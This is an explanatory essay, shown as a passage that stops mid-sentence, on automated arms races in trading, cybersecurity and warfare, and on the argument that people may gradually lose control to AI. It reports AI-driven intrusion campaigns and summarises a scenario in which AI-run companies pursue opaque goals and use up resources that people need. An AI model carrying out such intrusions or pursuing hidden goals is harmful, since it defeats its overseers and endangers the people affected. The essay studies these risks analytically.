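# Automated arms races in which defenders cannot return to human speed

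## What it means to be locked into machine speed

An automated arms race is a contest in which each side hands decisions to machines because its opponents have done so or soon may. Stock traders, computer security teams, email providers, banks and air defence crews take part in these races. Once an opponent's machines are too fast or too numerous for people to keep up with, a side that puts people back in charge of each decision may lose badly, so it may conclude that it cannot go back at all.

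Stock trading shows the gap between human and machine speed. An adult needs about a fifth of a second just to press a button when a shape appears on a screen. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, measured a mean of 213 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 1,469 New Zealanders, after correcting for equipment delays. On the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015, the winner of a trading race most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, according to Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. The human reaction time is about 21,000 to 43,000 times as long as that margin.

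Pressing a button when a shape appears takes no judgement. Woods and colleagues estimated that detecting the shape alone took 131 milliseconds, so a trader watching a screen would have lost before noticing that anything had happened. People have not sped up since Francis Galton took similar measurements in the late nineteenth century, but over about a decade traders went from counting milliseconds to microseconds (millionths of a second) and even nanoseconds (billionths).

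### Attackers, defenders and loops

Machine speed is a pace or volume of action at which no person can decide each case in time to affect the outcome. Latency measures pace as the time from an event until a side's response takes effect, including the time needed to learn of the event and choose the response. Throughput measures volume as the number of cases a side can handle in a given time.

The attacker chooses when and how to act, and the defender must respond. Neither term implies blame. In trading, a firm posts a quote, an offer to buy or sell at a stated price. When public news makes the quote outdated, another firm may try to trade against it before its owner can change it. The firm that takes the quote is the attacker and its owner is the defender, though one company may play both roles within the same minute. Roles change less often in computer security, though the organisation under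 attack often buys its defence from several others.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. Attackers choose whom to strike and when, and they need only one success. Defenders build their own networks, can monitor them, and can force an intruder through several layers of protection. The attacker's choice of when to strike bears most directly on speed, because an attacker can spend months preparing a move that takes a second, while the defender can start responding only when the move comes. How the defender prepared in the months before may therefore matter as much as how fast it reacts.

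Military writers have the most settled vocabulary for the human role in automated systems. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons by the amount of human involvement. A weapon with a human in the loop delivers force only on a person's command, while one with a human on the loop selects and attacks targets itself as a person watches and can override it. The same terms fit a bank that holds a payment until a clerk approves it, or one that lets software block payments while a clerk watches.

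Terms such as "human in the loop" are misleading unless one says which loop is meant. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. A pilot decides to launch it, but the missile then guides itself to the target with no human in the guidance loop. The Pentagon bases its distinction on the choice of target. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, explains that a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

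At machine speed, by definition, nobody can be in the loop for every case, but a person can still set limits beforehand or switch the system off. A person on the loop can do the same, but can meaningfully influence a single case only if there is enough time to understand it.

A side is locked in if it would lose more than it can bear by returning to human operation while the others do not. Such a return is called unilateral, and one that all sides make together is called joint. How much a side can bear varies a great deal. A small trading firm that lost every race might close within weeks, whereas a large bank could let some extra fraud through, repay its customers and carry on.

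### Too late, or too many

A side can become locked into machine speed because its people would respond too late. Adding staff does not help, since a thousand traders react no faster than one. A response is too late whenever the other side finishes first, however long the contest lasts. In trading the margin may be microseconds, while the race in software security between repairing a flaw and exploiting it is far slower. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that defenders who keep to workflows at human speed will see attackers exploit flaws before users can develop and install the repairs.

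The other route is volume, where each case may allow plenty of time but there may be too many for people to handle, as with spam. Suppose an email provider receives a million messages a day and a reviewer needs ten seconds to judge each one. A reviewer who never pauses can judge 2,880 messages in an eight-hour shift, so the provider needs 348 reviewers on duty every day. If each works five days a week, it must employ 488. At ten million messages a day, it needs 3,473 on duty, an increase of 3,125. The senders can produce that tenfold increase by changing a setting in their software.

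Even a small shortage of reviewers creates a growing backlog. With 300 reviewers, the provider clears 864,000 messages a day and leaves 136,000 unreviewed. After a week the backlog is 952,000 messages, nearly a full day's mail. The provider must then let messages through unread or deliver them later and later.

A defender who faces too many messages, rather than too little time, can divide the work between software and people. If software settles 99 per cent of the million messages, four reviewers can read the remaining 10,000. At ten million messages, 35 reviewers would be enough. The defender still depends on machines, but people can decide the hard cases, provided that those cases can wait. A race that lasts a few microseconds leaves no time to pass any cases to a person.

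Official warnings tend to mix problems of time with problems of volume. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report Executive Summary* (2021) lists cyberattacks, disinformation, drone swarms and missiles together, and concludes that human operators could not keep up with any of them without help from AI. A single missile is mainly a problem of time, disinformation is largely one of volume, and a swarm may be both. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) emphasises volume, stating that without AI-enabled defences, critical infrastructure would face more autonomous attacks than human defenders can handle. Defenders must also protect every asset all the time, so each extra attempt adds to their work even when it fails.

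### A game with two sides

Either route can push a side to automate even if it would rather not. Suppose two rivals can each either keep people making decisions or automate. The invented numbers below show what one side gets from each combination. Its rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival stays human | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay human** | 5 | 0 |
| **Automate** | 7 | 3 |

Automating brings a side 7 instead of 5 if its rival stays human, and 3 instead of 0 if the rival automates. Each side therefore does better by automating, whatever the other does. Both automate and end up with 3, although each would have had 5 if both had stayed human.

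This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story of two prisoners who both confess although both would do better by keeping silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of each side's payoffs, from best to worst: exploiting the other side, joint restraint, joint conflict, and being the only one to hold back. A side does not need to know how its rival values these outcomes, because automating gives it a better payoff whatever the rival does.

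Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found the same structure in stock trading. In their model, all the firms would be better off if they could commit themselves not to invest in speed, yet each gains by investing. (Their firms choose how much speed to buy, and all of them already use machines.)

Three views of automated races differ on which numbers are realistic. On the first, the table above is about right, so no side can safely return to human speed. The commission came close to this view when it called defence without AI against machine-speed opponents "an invitation to disaster".

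On another view, preparation raises the slow side's payoff. Suppose that a well-prepared side gets 4 instead of 0 when its rival automates. Automating in reply would bring it only 3, so it has no reason to follow. Any payoff above 3 would have the same effect. The rival still gains by automating, since it gets 7 instead of 5, but the race stops there, with one side fast and the other slow. Game theorists call this ordering of payoffs chicken. If good preparation also cut the fast side's payoff from 7 to less than 5, the rival would have no reason to start.

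Jervis (1978) made the same argument about states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. A state that loses little when others exploit it can wait to see what they do, and need not match their arms in peacetime. But people disagree about how much they stand to lose. Jervis recounts that in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead made catastrophe all but certain. Security specialists now have a similar disagreement about cyberattacks. *Machine Speed is a lie*, by Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017 and writes as MalwareTech (2026), argues that familiar defences can prevent even the fastest attacks and that none of them requires AI.

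The remaining view is that the rules of the contest are to blame. The gatekeeper, the body that runs or regulates the place where opponents meet, such as an exchange or a court, can change those rules. Suppose a new rule subtracts 4 from the payoff of every automated side in the original table. A side that automates alone now gets 3, less than the 5 it would have had by staying human. If both sides automate, each gets minus 1, and either could get 0 instead by returning to human operation. Human operation is now the best choice whatever the rival does.

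That cost has to exceed 3 to make human operation the better choice for each side whatever the other does. A cost between 2 and 3 produces a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to stay human if it trusts the other to do the same, and to automate if it does not. A rule that binds only one side harms that side. At a cost of 4, the bound side returns to human operation and gets 0, while its unbound rival gets 7. A rule can also end a race for speed without restoring human operation. Budish and colleagues want exchanges to make tiny speed advantages nearly worthless, but they expect algorithms to keep trading.

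Automation can also leave both sides better off. Suppose the original table gave two automated sides 6 each. Both would still automate, but a side that returned to human speed alone would now fall from 6 to 0, a bigger drop than before, so both would be more tightly locked in despite having gained. Trading partly fits this pattern. Aquilina and colleagues note that the move from human dealers to electronic markets clearly made trading cheaper overall, with most of the improvement apparently coming between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Budish and colleagues argue that trading costs more than it needs to, but they do not say that it costs more than it did in the human era. The payoffs may also change over time. The National Academies expects AI to favour attackers in the near term, but sees a possible lasting advantage for defenders, who can watch their own systems continuously in a way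 that outsiders cannot easily copy.

### Losing, returning alone and returning together

People who warn about these races often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that the slow side loses, that no side can return to human speed alone, and that the sides cannot all return together.

A slow side can do worse than its rival without being locked in. In the version with good preparation, it gets 4 while its automated rival gets 7, but automating would leave it with only 3. Proof that slower traders or defenders do worse than their opponents is therefore not enough to show that they are locked in. We also need to know what they would have got by automating, and whether they can tolerate the difference.

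In the original table, a side's payoff drops from 3 to 0 if it returns to human speed alone. If it cannot survive on 0, it cannot return alone and is locked in.

This does not rule out a joint return to human speed, which would raise each side's payoff in the same table from 3 to 5. But either side could then break the agreement and get 7. Jervis writes of the prisoner's dilemma that each player would give up the power to defect if the others were similarly restrained, but will keep it if they are not. Today's leaders also cannot bind their successors. Proving a joint return impossible would require showing that nobody can check whether a rival has really put people back in charge, or that nobody can penalize cheating enough to deter it.

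A joint return also requires an opponent who wants one. Two trading firms might both welcome a slower market, but a spammer who had to write each message by hand would probably have no business left, so the table's 5 for mutual restraint does not apply to him. The cyber attackers on Lohn's list include states, criminals and thrill seekers, and the thrill seekers seem to have no one who could negotiate for them.

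Even when both sides could return to human speed together, people inside a race can fail to consider it. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the Persian-Afghan border. Its author reasoned that if Britain and Russia both built one, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, but if only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. He favoured building, and never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

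## The view that there is no way back

Pessimists about automated races argue that each handover of decisions to machines makes the next one harder to avoid and harder to undo. They extend the single choice between people and machines in the payoff tables above to a long series of choices, in which the payoff from human operation keeps falling until going back would put anyone who tried it at too great a disadvantage.

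*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest case for this view. It describes a process in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and government through many separate decisions to hand tasks to AI, without any AI seizing power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar loss of control as a threat to national security. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who once worked as an algorithmic stock trader, had earlier described such a process through a set of stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

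### How delegation feeds on itself

The arms race begins when one competitor gains speed by letting machines make decisions. Critch imagines software that analyses a company's cash flows and internal communications and recommends more profitable decisions. In his scenario, managers find that it can do nearly all their work, and companies that let it take over close deals faster than the rest. Kulveit and colleagues expect such companies to get more work done too, because an AI system can be copied for the price of the computing power and run day and night, while a human expert takes years to train.

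The other competitors then delegate to survive. "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not," Kulveit and colleagues write. Unlike the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, which only give each side a reason to automate, displacement can remove a side that refuses. A firm whose directors keep human oversight on principle may lose its customers to one without it, and after enough such failures every surviving firm is automated. Making some directors more cautious would change which firms fail, but the survivors would still be automated.

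Once most competitors have delegated work to AI, keeping up requires delegating more. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to start with emails and routine administration, then run projects and departments, and eventually manage supply chains too large for any person to handle. Each step speeds up business, so "still more AI is required simply to keep pace".

The pressure also reaches organisations that were not competing at first. In one version of Critch's story, the automated companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies. In another, some banks automate and win the companies' business. Governments demand more detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries either relax their rules or fall behind. If Critch is right, gatekeepers such as banks and regulators offer less protection than they seem to, because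 they may be competing with each other too.

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect people to lose the skills they would need to resume command, and essential services to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would deprive people of their livelihoods. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of skill can start before machines can do the work. Few people want to train for years for work that a machine may soon do, and the resulting shortage makes automation more necessary. A bank that stops hiring junior fraud analysts today will have few senior ones in ten years, even if it is then unhappy with its software.

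People may lose their bargaining position along with their skills. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served human interests largely because they needed human work. Employers had to worry about strikes, and governments depended on taxpayers and on soldiers who might refuse orders. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and kept order with machines could ignore its citizens more easily. Citizens might ask that state to share the profits from AI, but they would then depend on it for their income. The companies could spend their growing wealth on influencing its policies.

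Lost skill also changes the payoffs, so two sides that cannot leave the race alone might also stop wanting to leave it together. Suppose both sides in the original table have automated, for a payoff of 3 each, and have since lost their trained staff, so that joint human operation would now bring each only 2 instead of 5. Neither would agree to go back, even if it trusted the other completely, because each would rather keep its 3. Before going back was worthwhile, they would have to rebuild their workforces while still competing.

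### War too fast for human command

The argument is starkest for armed forces, because a defeated state can lose far more than a bankrupt company. John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, called the end point "hyperwar". C4ISRNET (2017), a defence news outlet, reported that they pictured swarms of autonomous weapons fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks, and making decisions in real time without people. According to *AI Will Change War* (2021), a summary of a talk by the two men, hyperwar would be so automated that it would "collapse the decision action loop", in which commanders decide, act and decide again.

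Chinese officers have written about a similar threshold. Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's command college expected the pace of combat to rise until it reached a "singularity", where the human brain can no longer cope and "must give up most of the decision-making power" to machines. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, quotes Chen in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*.

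According to Scharre, armies have reason to delegate to software because it can control more units as well as act faster. A human commander can direct only a few units at once, so armies group squads of about seven to fourteen soldiers into platoons, platoons into companies, and so on. Software has no such limit and could coordinate thousands of drones attacking from many directions. If that worked on a large scale, Scharre writes, other militaries might have to do the same to survive.

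In a December 2025 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre recalled Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, asking how the United States would respond if competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines' decisions are bad but faster. Work was imagining an army that might feel compelled to copy its rival's machines even though its own officers had better judgement.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) apply Kulveit and colleagues' argument to armed forces. They expect military leaders to conclude that machines should replace human operators because the machines are faster and possibly cheaper. A leader who declined to adopt them might look irresponsible. As the machines took over, operations would become too complex for people to oversee meaningfully.

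*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that smaller conflicts also create this pressure, because they make speed, scale and autonomy seem more valuable and so encourage armies to take people out of decision-making. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that weaker states might automate nuclear decisions because they are losing ground, and cites the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching a retaliatory strike, as a precedent.

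Scharre does not say that any of this must happen. He thinks a battlefield singularity is unlikely in the near or medium term, and that large-scale swarm warfare is decades away, "if at all". He also told 80,000 Hours that militaries can choose how they use the technology, and that finding the best use for a new weapon has usually mattered more than getting it first.

### Why obedient machines would not stop the spiral

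Much AI safety research aims at intent alignment, which means that an AI system tries to do what the person or organization it acts for, its principal, wants. Intent alignment protects a principal from its own AI systems but not from a rival's, and a principal that fears a rival may want to hand over more decisions to its own systems.

Suppose a company's AI chief executive consults the board every week and does whatever the board wants. A competitor's AI does not wait for meetings and starts winning contracts. The board tells its AI to consult monthly, and later only in emergencies. The AI warns that it will misjudge the board's wishes more often, but obeys when the board tells it to go ahead. People made each choice for a sensible reason, yet the board now decides very little. The competitor's board may have gone through the same steps with an equally obedient AI, and both boards may wish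 their AIs still consulted them every week.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. The two boards have lost control in this sense. Their machines follow orders, but neither board can now choose a slower way of doing business and expect to succeed.

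Critch makes a related point with a story about two countries that each build a system to detect an attack. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other the warnings go to people who have public instructions to retaliate. In both versions a system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone. Critch grants that more reliable detectors would make this less likely, but he also blames the policy of answering one threat of annihilation with another.

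But real people do not always follow such instructions. Fujimoto and Benz recount that in 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a false alarm when his system showed five incoming American missiles. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

Critch's longer story about automated companies gives weaker support to the claim that obedience would not help. Those companies end up with opaque goals left over from their training, and they use up the land, water and oxygen that people need. Their shareholders presumably did not want this, so the AI in the story is not obedient. An AI that served its shareholders could run the whole company at machine speed, pay them the profits and protect their food supply.

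Losing control over decisions is different from losing their benefits. Intent alignment does not prevent the first loss, but it should make the second less likely. Kulveit and colleagues allow for an outcome in which people stay rich but lose their influence over the economy, and a worse one in which they cannot meet their basic needs. Obedient AI might even slow the spiral if principals used it to bargain with one another. The remedies that Kulveit and colleagues suggest include AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with the competition.

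### Evidence and analogy

The pessimists' evidence is strongest for the early stages of the spiral, and they rely on analogy for how it ends. Kulveit and colleagues report that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US economic output, and that about 60 per cent of output has gone to pay for labour for more than a century. So the economy still depends on people, and a century of automation did not push them out of production. The argument therefore works only if AI differs from earlier machines. They say it does, because it could take over almost all mental work and leave people nothing to move on to.

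They illustrate the effect on governments with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The comparison has a historical basis, but an oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries. Hendrycks and colleagues compare dependence on AI with dependence on power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm, but they give no example of an organisation that tried and failed to put people back in charge. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre's main example of a race in speed was stock trading.

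*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled before it could do some essential kind of work, the people who did that work would keep their bargaining power.

The view predicts that organisations that keep human approval will lose ground to those that drop it, sometimes even when people make the better decisions. It also predicts that delegation will spread from fast decisions to slower ones, and from competitors to the bodies that supervise them, and that going back will become harder over time. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. Rising figures would confirm that people are delegating, but not that they are unable to stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets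 a stricter test for permanent disempowerment, which dependence or temporary delegation would not meet. People must have lost their influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it.

A side that automated, went back to human operation and survived would be evidence against the view. So would a slow side that prospered for years among faster rivals, or a stable division of labour in which machines make the quick moves and people still choose the goals. Chin and colleagues note that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. But the word "eventually" makes the view hard to refute, because a slow firm that is thriving now could still fail later, and Kulveit and colleagues give no date by which it should have failed.

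### From "each side delegates" to "no one can reverse it"

Even if every side has delegated, they may not be stuck, because competitors have sometimes accepted common limits. Fujimoto and Benz point to the United States and the Soviet Union, which built up their nuclear arsenals for decades and then signed treaties restricting them. Such limits can lapse, however. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

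Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it. Countries that accept limits may also fall behind those that refuse. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt to AI development because nobody could verify it and because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid. Yet their own plan depends on restraint between rivals, since they expect states to hold back from an all-out bid for dominance in AI for fear that others would sabotage it. They also call it increasingly essential to integrate AI, with care, into military command, so their plan would restrain the race for dominance but add to the race to use AI in command.

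Critch is more hopeful about a joint return than his stories suggest. He compares a competitive process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's plan than to keep one member away. He therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure on everyone to a tolerable level. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country should insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their forces, since hostile officers may be less dangerous than machines without human compassion.

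One side may also be able to act alone. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They want the United States to make AI safer both on its own and by agreement. By the pessimists' reasoning, timing matters because a joint return to human speed is worth less once the trained people have gone.

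## The view that preparation matters more than speed

People who stress preparation accept that attacks are fast and getting faster, but deny that defenders must match their pace. For example, defenders do not have to catch an intruder quickly if he can find nothing useful to steal on their network. Most people who hold this view write about computer security, where defenders build the systems they protect and can change them before anyone attacks.

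### Defences that do not need to react

Marcus Hutchins points out in his MalwareTech essay that attackers used automation long before generative AI. Worms, which copy themselves from computer to computer, have spread without human help since 1988. Language models are slow by comparison. The WannaCry worm could have infected hundreds of computers in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". A leading model would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to work through a text as long as his essay.

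People still carry out one stage of the most damaging attacks by hand. A ransomware gang, which locks an organisation's files and demands payment, often gets into a single computer through an automated campaign. Its members then look for a way to take control of the whole network from there. Companies selling AI defences warn that AI will soon automate this stage. Hutchins thinks a short, ordinary program could already do it on most networks, and that gangs have not bothered to write one because they succeed often enough without it.

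His main example is password theft. When a technician logs on remotely to an employee's Windows computer, the computer may keep a scrambled version of the technician's password, called a hash, in memory. Many systems accept the hash in place of the password, so an intruder who copies it can log on elsewhere as the technician. If the technician's account controls the whole network, the intruder then controls it too.

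Defenders can break this chain in several places before any attack begins. Credential Guard, a Windows feature, keeps the hashes in a compartment that an intruder in the main operating system cannot read. Another Microsoft tool, LAPS, stops an organisation's computers from sharing one administrator password, so a stolen password opens only one machine. Segmentation divides a network with firewalls that block connections between computers that don't need to communicate. Administrators can also give each account only the privileges it needs and keep their most powerful accounts off ordinary employees' computers.

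These measures work at any attack speed because they remove a step that the attacker needs. A program that tries a blocked connection a million times a day will fail every time. Speed still helps an attacker find mistakes in the preparation, such as one forgotten computer with the old password. Hutchins therefore wants several layers of defense and regular exercises that assume someone has already broken in.

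Where prevention fails, he wants software to follow a fixed rule. If it detects an attempt to copy hashes, it should disconnect the computer and lock the account at once, and people can investigate afterwards. Most security products can already do this without AI. In many organisations, however, an alert goes to an analyst, then a manager, then another department that decides what to do, which can take days. If the repair alone takes 30 minutes and an average intruder moves to another computer after 29, using AI to read the alert in a thousandth of a second will not stop the intruder in time.

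Automatic systems sometimes lock out innocent employees. Suppose each false alarm makes one person lose an hour of work, while a ransomware attack stops 1,000 people from working for a 40-hour week, a loss of 40,000 hours. Automatic lockouts then save more work than they lose as long as they produce fewer than 40,000 false alarms for each attack they prevent. False alarms are more serious for a computer that controls a power station, where one wrong disconnection could do great harm and an attacker might set off the alarm on purpose.

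The rule also locks accounts without anyone approving each lockout. Hutchins's defender can do without AI but not without automation, because a company that went back to having a clerk confirm every lockout would again be racing the intruder. The company would therefore be unable to go back, but it would depend only on a simple rule that its own staff chose and can understand.

### How often attackers use AI

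Hutchins's second claim, that few attackers use generative AI, is weaker than his first. The flyingpenguin blog post *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* endorses all his recommended defences but objects to his evidence. Hutchins accepts the breakout times published by the security company CrowdStrike as "solid numbers", yet discounts its finding, from the same data, that attacks by AI-enabled adversaries rose 89 per cent. He also relies on his own years of watching criminal groups, which outsiders can check no better than CrowdStrike's records.

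The first objection is only partly fair. Hutchins's main complaint about the 89 per cent figure was that it did not show that AI caused faster breakouts, and he argues that his advice would hold even if it did. But he also notes that breakout times were falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and flyingpenguin replies that programmers could use the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot from June 2021. CrowdStrike's graph begins in 2021, so it covers very little time before such tools existed.

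The reply also describes two AI-run campaigns that Hutchins leaves out. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The blog questions this report because nobody outside Anthropic corroborated it, and relies more on logs that the research group OALABS published in June. These show an amateur in Addis Ababa breaking into at least fourteen companies using commercial AI models and instructions as brief as "recon this". The amateur's success undermines the claim that attackers have little use for AI, but it would undermine the advice about preparation only if those companies had followed that advice.

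The two writers also disagree about cost. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a deliberately vulnerable, undefended simulated network, and the model took full control in three of ten attempts. Hutchins estimates that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000 and says a gang could hire people for that money. According to flyingpenguin, only about forty approved organisations could use Mythos, so criminals' costs depend on cheaper models. Flyingpenguin also says that one set-up of cheaper models matched two of Mythos's best-known discoveries of software flaws for 75 cents. That figure isn't directly comparable with Hutchins's, because finding a flaw is only one step towards taking over a network.

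The test result is also out of date. The institute found that Mythos was still improving with more computing time, and stronger models have followed. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that the OpenAI model also produced 948 working programs for gaining higher privileges on Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. Defenders who rely on AI being a clumsy intruder have only temporary protection, while blocking a connection does not depend on the intruder being clumsy.

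### Which parts of a conflict AI speeds up

Lohn treats speed more carefully than either writer, because he separates the small actions in a cyberattack from the decisions around them. Scanning a network, downloading malicious software or changing a file's permissions already happens at digital speed. AI will do little to speed these actions up, since large neural networks are slow by computing standards and signals cannot travel faster than light. Attackers may also go slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

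AI can do far more for technical work that takes people days or months. Lohn's examples include finding flaws, writing fixes, working out how a finished program operates, and building decoy systems to lure intruders. But an attack has several steps, and the slowest limits how quickly it can be completed. If an attacker needs ten days to find a flaw and twenty to study the target, the attack still takes twenty days even if AI finds the flaw instantly.

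Operational and strategic decisions, such as whether to attack a rival's power grid, sit above these technical tasks. Lohn expects these decisions to stay slow as long as people want control over the agents acting for them. Even handing the decisions to a superhuman machine might not remove the delay, because someone still has to find out what the people with a stake in the outcome want, and their wishes differ and often go unstated.

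He then concedes to the pessimists that leaders who fear a rival will gain by delegating such decisions may delegate their own, and that this fear may do more to spread AI in strategic decision-making than any improvement in AI itself. Preparation can therefore stop a race only if leaders trust it. In the earlier game with good preparation, a side got 4 by staying human and 3 by automating. If its leaders underestimated their preparation and expected only 2 from staying human, they would automate and get 3 instead of 4.

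Lohn agrees with Hutchins that defenders can make many of their decisions in advance. They can prepare network settings for several levels of alert, and a computer will switch to them just as fast on a person's order as on an AI's. An AI could adapt better to a surprise, but an attacker might trick it into shutting down healthy systems. Defenders can also slow the attacker down. Password systems already lock users out after too many wrong guesses, and a network could hold back the few actions that matter most, such as large file transfers or mass encryption, until a person approves them.

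The volume of attacks is harder to plan for. Suppose a network has four independent layers of defence, each of which stops nine attempts in ten. One attempt in 10,000 gets through. If AI lets attackers try ten times as often, they succeed ten times as often, unless the defender adds a fifth layer that is just as good. Real layers may not be independent. Lohn mentions Heartbleed, a single flaw that exposed the private information of websites' users without the attacker having to get past any other defence.

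Lohn observes that defenders need permission to buy tools, wipe computers and install updates, while attackers usually need much less. An organisation can prepare by granting some of these permissions in advance, for instance by approving all future versions of a product it already uses. But this is risky because updates can be faulty. In 2024 one from CrowdStrike crashed computers across many industries and grounded flights.

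### Why human judgment may gain value

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that AI will make people more important in war, even though armies cannot redesign a battlefield as a company can redesign its network. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank. Judgment means deciding what matters, such as how much risk to nearby civilians a commander will accept to destroy the tank.

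Machine learning makes prediction cheaper. When a good becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, so cheaper bread raises demand for butter. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), an earlier version of the argument, finds the same pattern in military history. When armies gained precise weapons and better sensors, they needed larger headquarters and better-educated staff to decide how to use them.

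If officers can say exactly what to do in each situation, a machine can apply that judgment to thousands of cases, much as Hutchins's software applies its rule about lockouts. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to work for logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. In strategy and command, both are usually lacking and people have the advantage. In intelligence and planning, data may be plentiful but hard to interpret, so people and machines have to work together. A clear goal with poor data is the dangerous combination, because a weapon with precise orders to destroy enemy vehicles may then fire on its own side.

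An enemy also has good reason to change the problem a machine has learned to solve. Facing an army with fast automated targeting, it might corrupt the data the AI learns from, spread disinformation or try to split the army's alliances. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make wars drag on, whereas people who predict hyperwar expect it to speed them up. Both could be right, because each engagement could end in seconds while the war lasts for years.

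But even if judgment becomes more valuable, people may have no more time to exercise it. An officer who sees a missile ten seconds before impact has at most ten seconds to decide, however important the decision is. The argument still gives armies a reason to settle more questions before fighting starts and to keep people in the many decisions that can wait.

The economic theory behind the military argument is also conditional. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, who developed it, found that in complex settings the effect of better prediction on judgment depends a great deal on whether it allows automated decisions. AI agents can now plan and complete long tasks, and a system might predict what its commander would choose. The commander would still have to decide what to value, but perhaps only once. People may also use their judgment badly. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), writing as the United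 States used AI decision aids in its war against Iran, describe fears that officers will trust such advice too much or reject it too soon.

### Slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make an argument related to Goldfarb and Lindsay's, but base it on how slowly organisations change rather than on what people are good at. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society, but they expect the pace of that transformation to depend more on people and organisations than on the technology. For example, AI may find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials still take years.

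They do not want to keep every such delay. They argue that someone should ask whether drug testing could be faster and still safe, and that institutions need serious reform even though they provide stability. They also expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they think society needs resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover, as well as AI systems that behave as intended. They call resilience the most neglected defence. Lohn gives examples of it, such as secure backups, paper ballots, and equipment that people can still operate by hand. He warns that automation can erode people's ability to operate equipment manually, as in a car without a steering wheel.

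If organisations adopt AI slowly, the spiral that Kulveit and colleagues describe should take longer, giving rivals more time to agree on limits. In a contest with criminals, though, slow adoption mostly delays defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because no standard methods exist for assuring their quality, while attackers face no such constraint.

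### Could automated defenders end the race?

The most hopeful version of this view is that there will be a race for a while and defenders will win it. In April 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced that it had fixed 271 security flaws found by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* states, "The defects are finite, and we are entering a world where we can finally ..." Zero-days are flaws that attackers can use before the software's maker knows about them.

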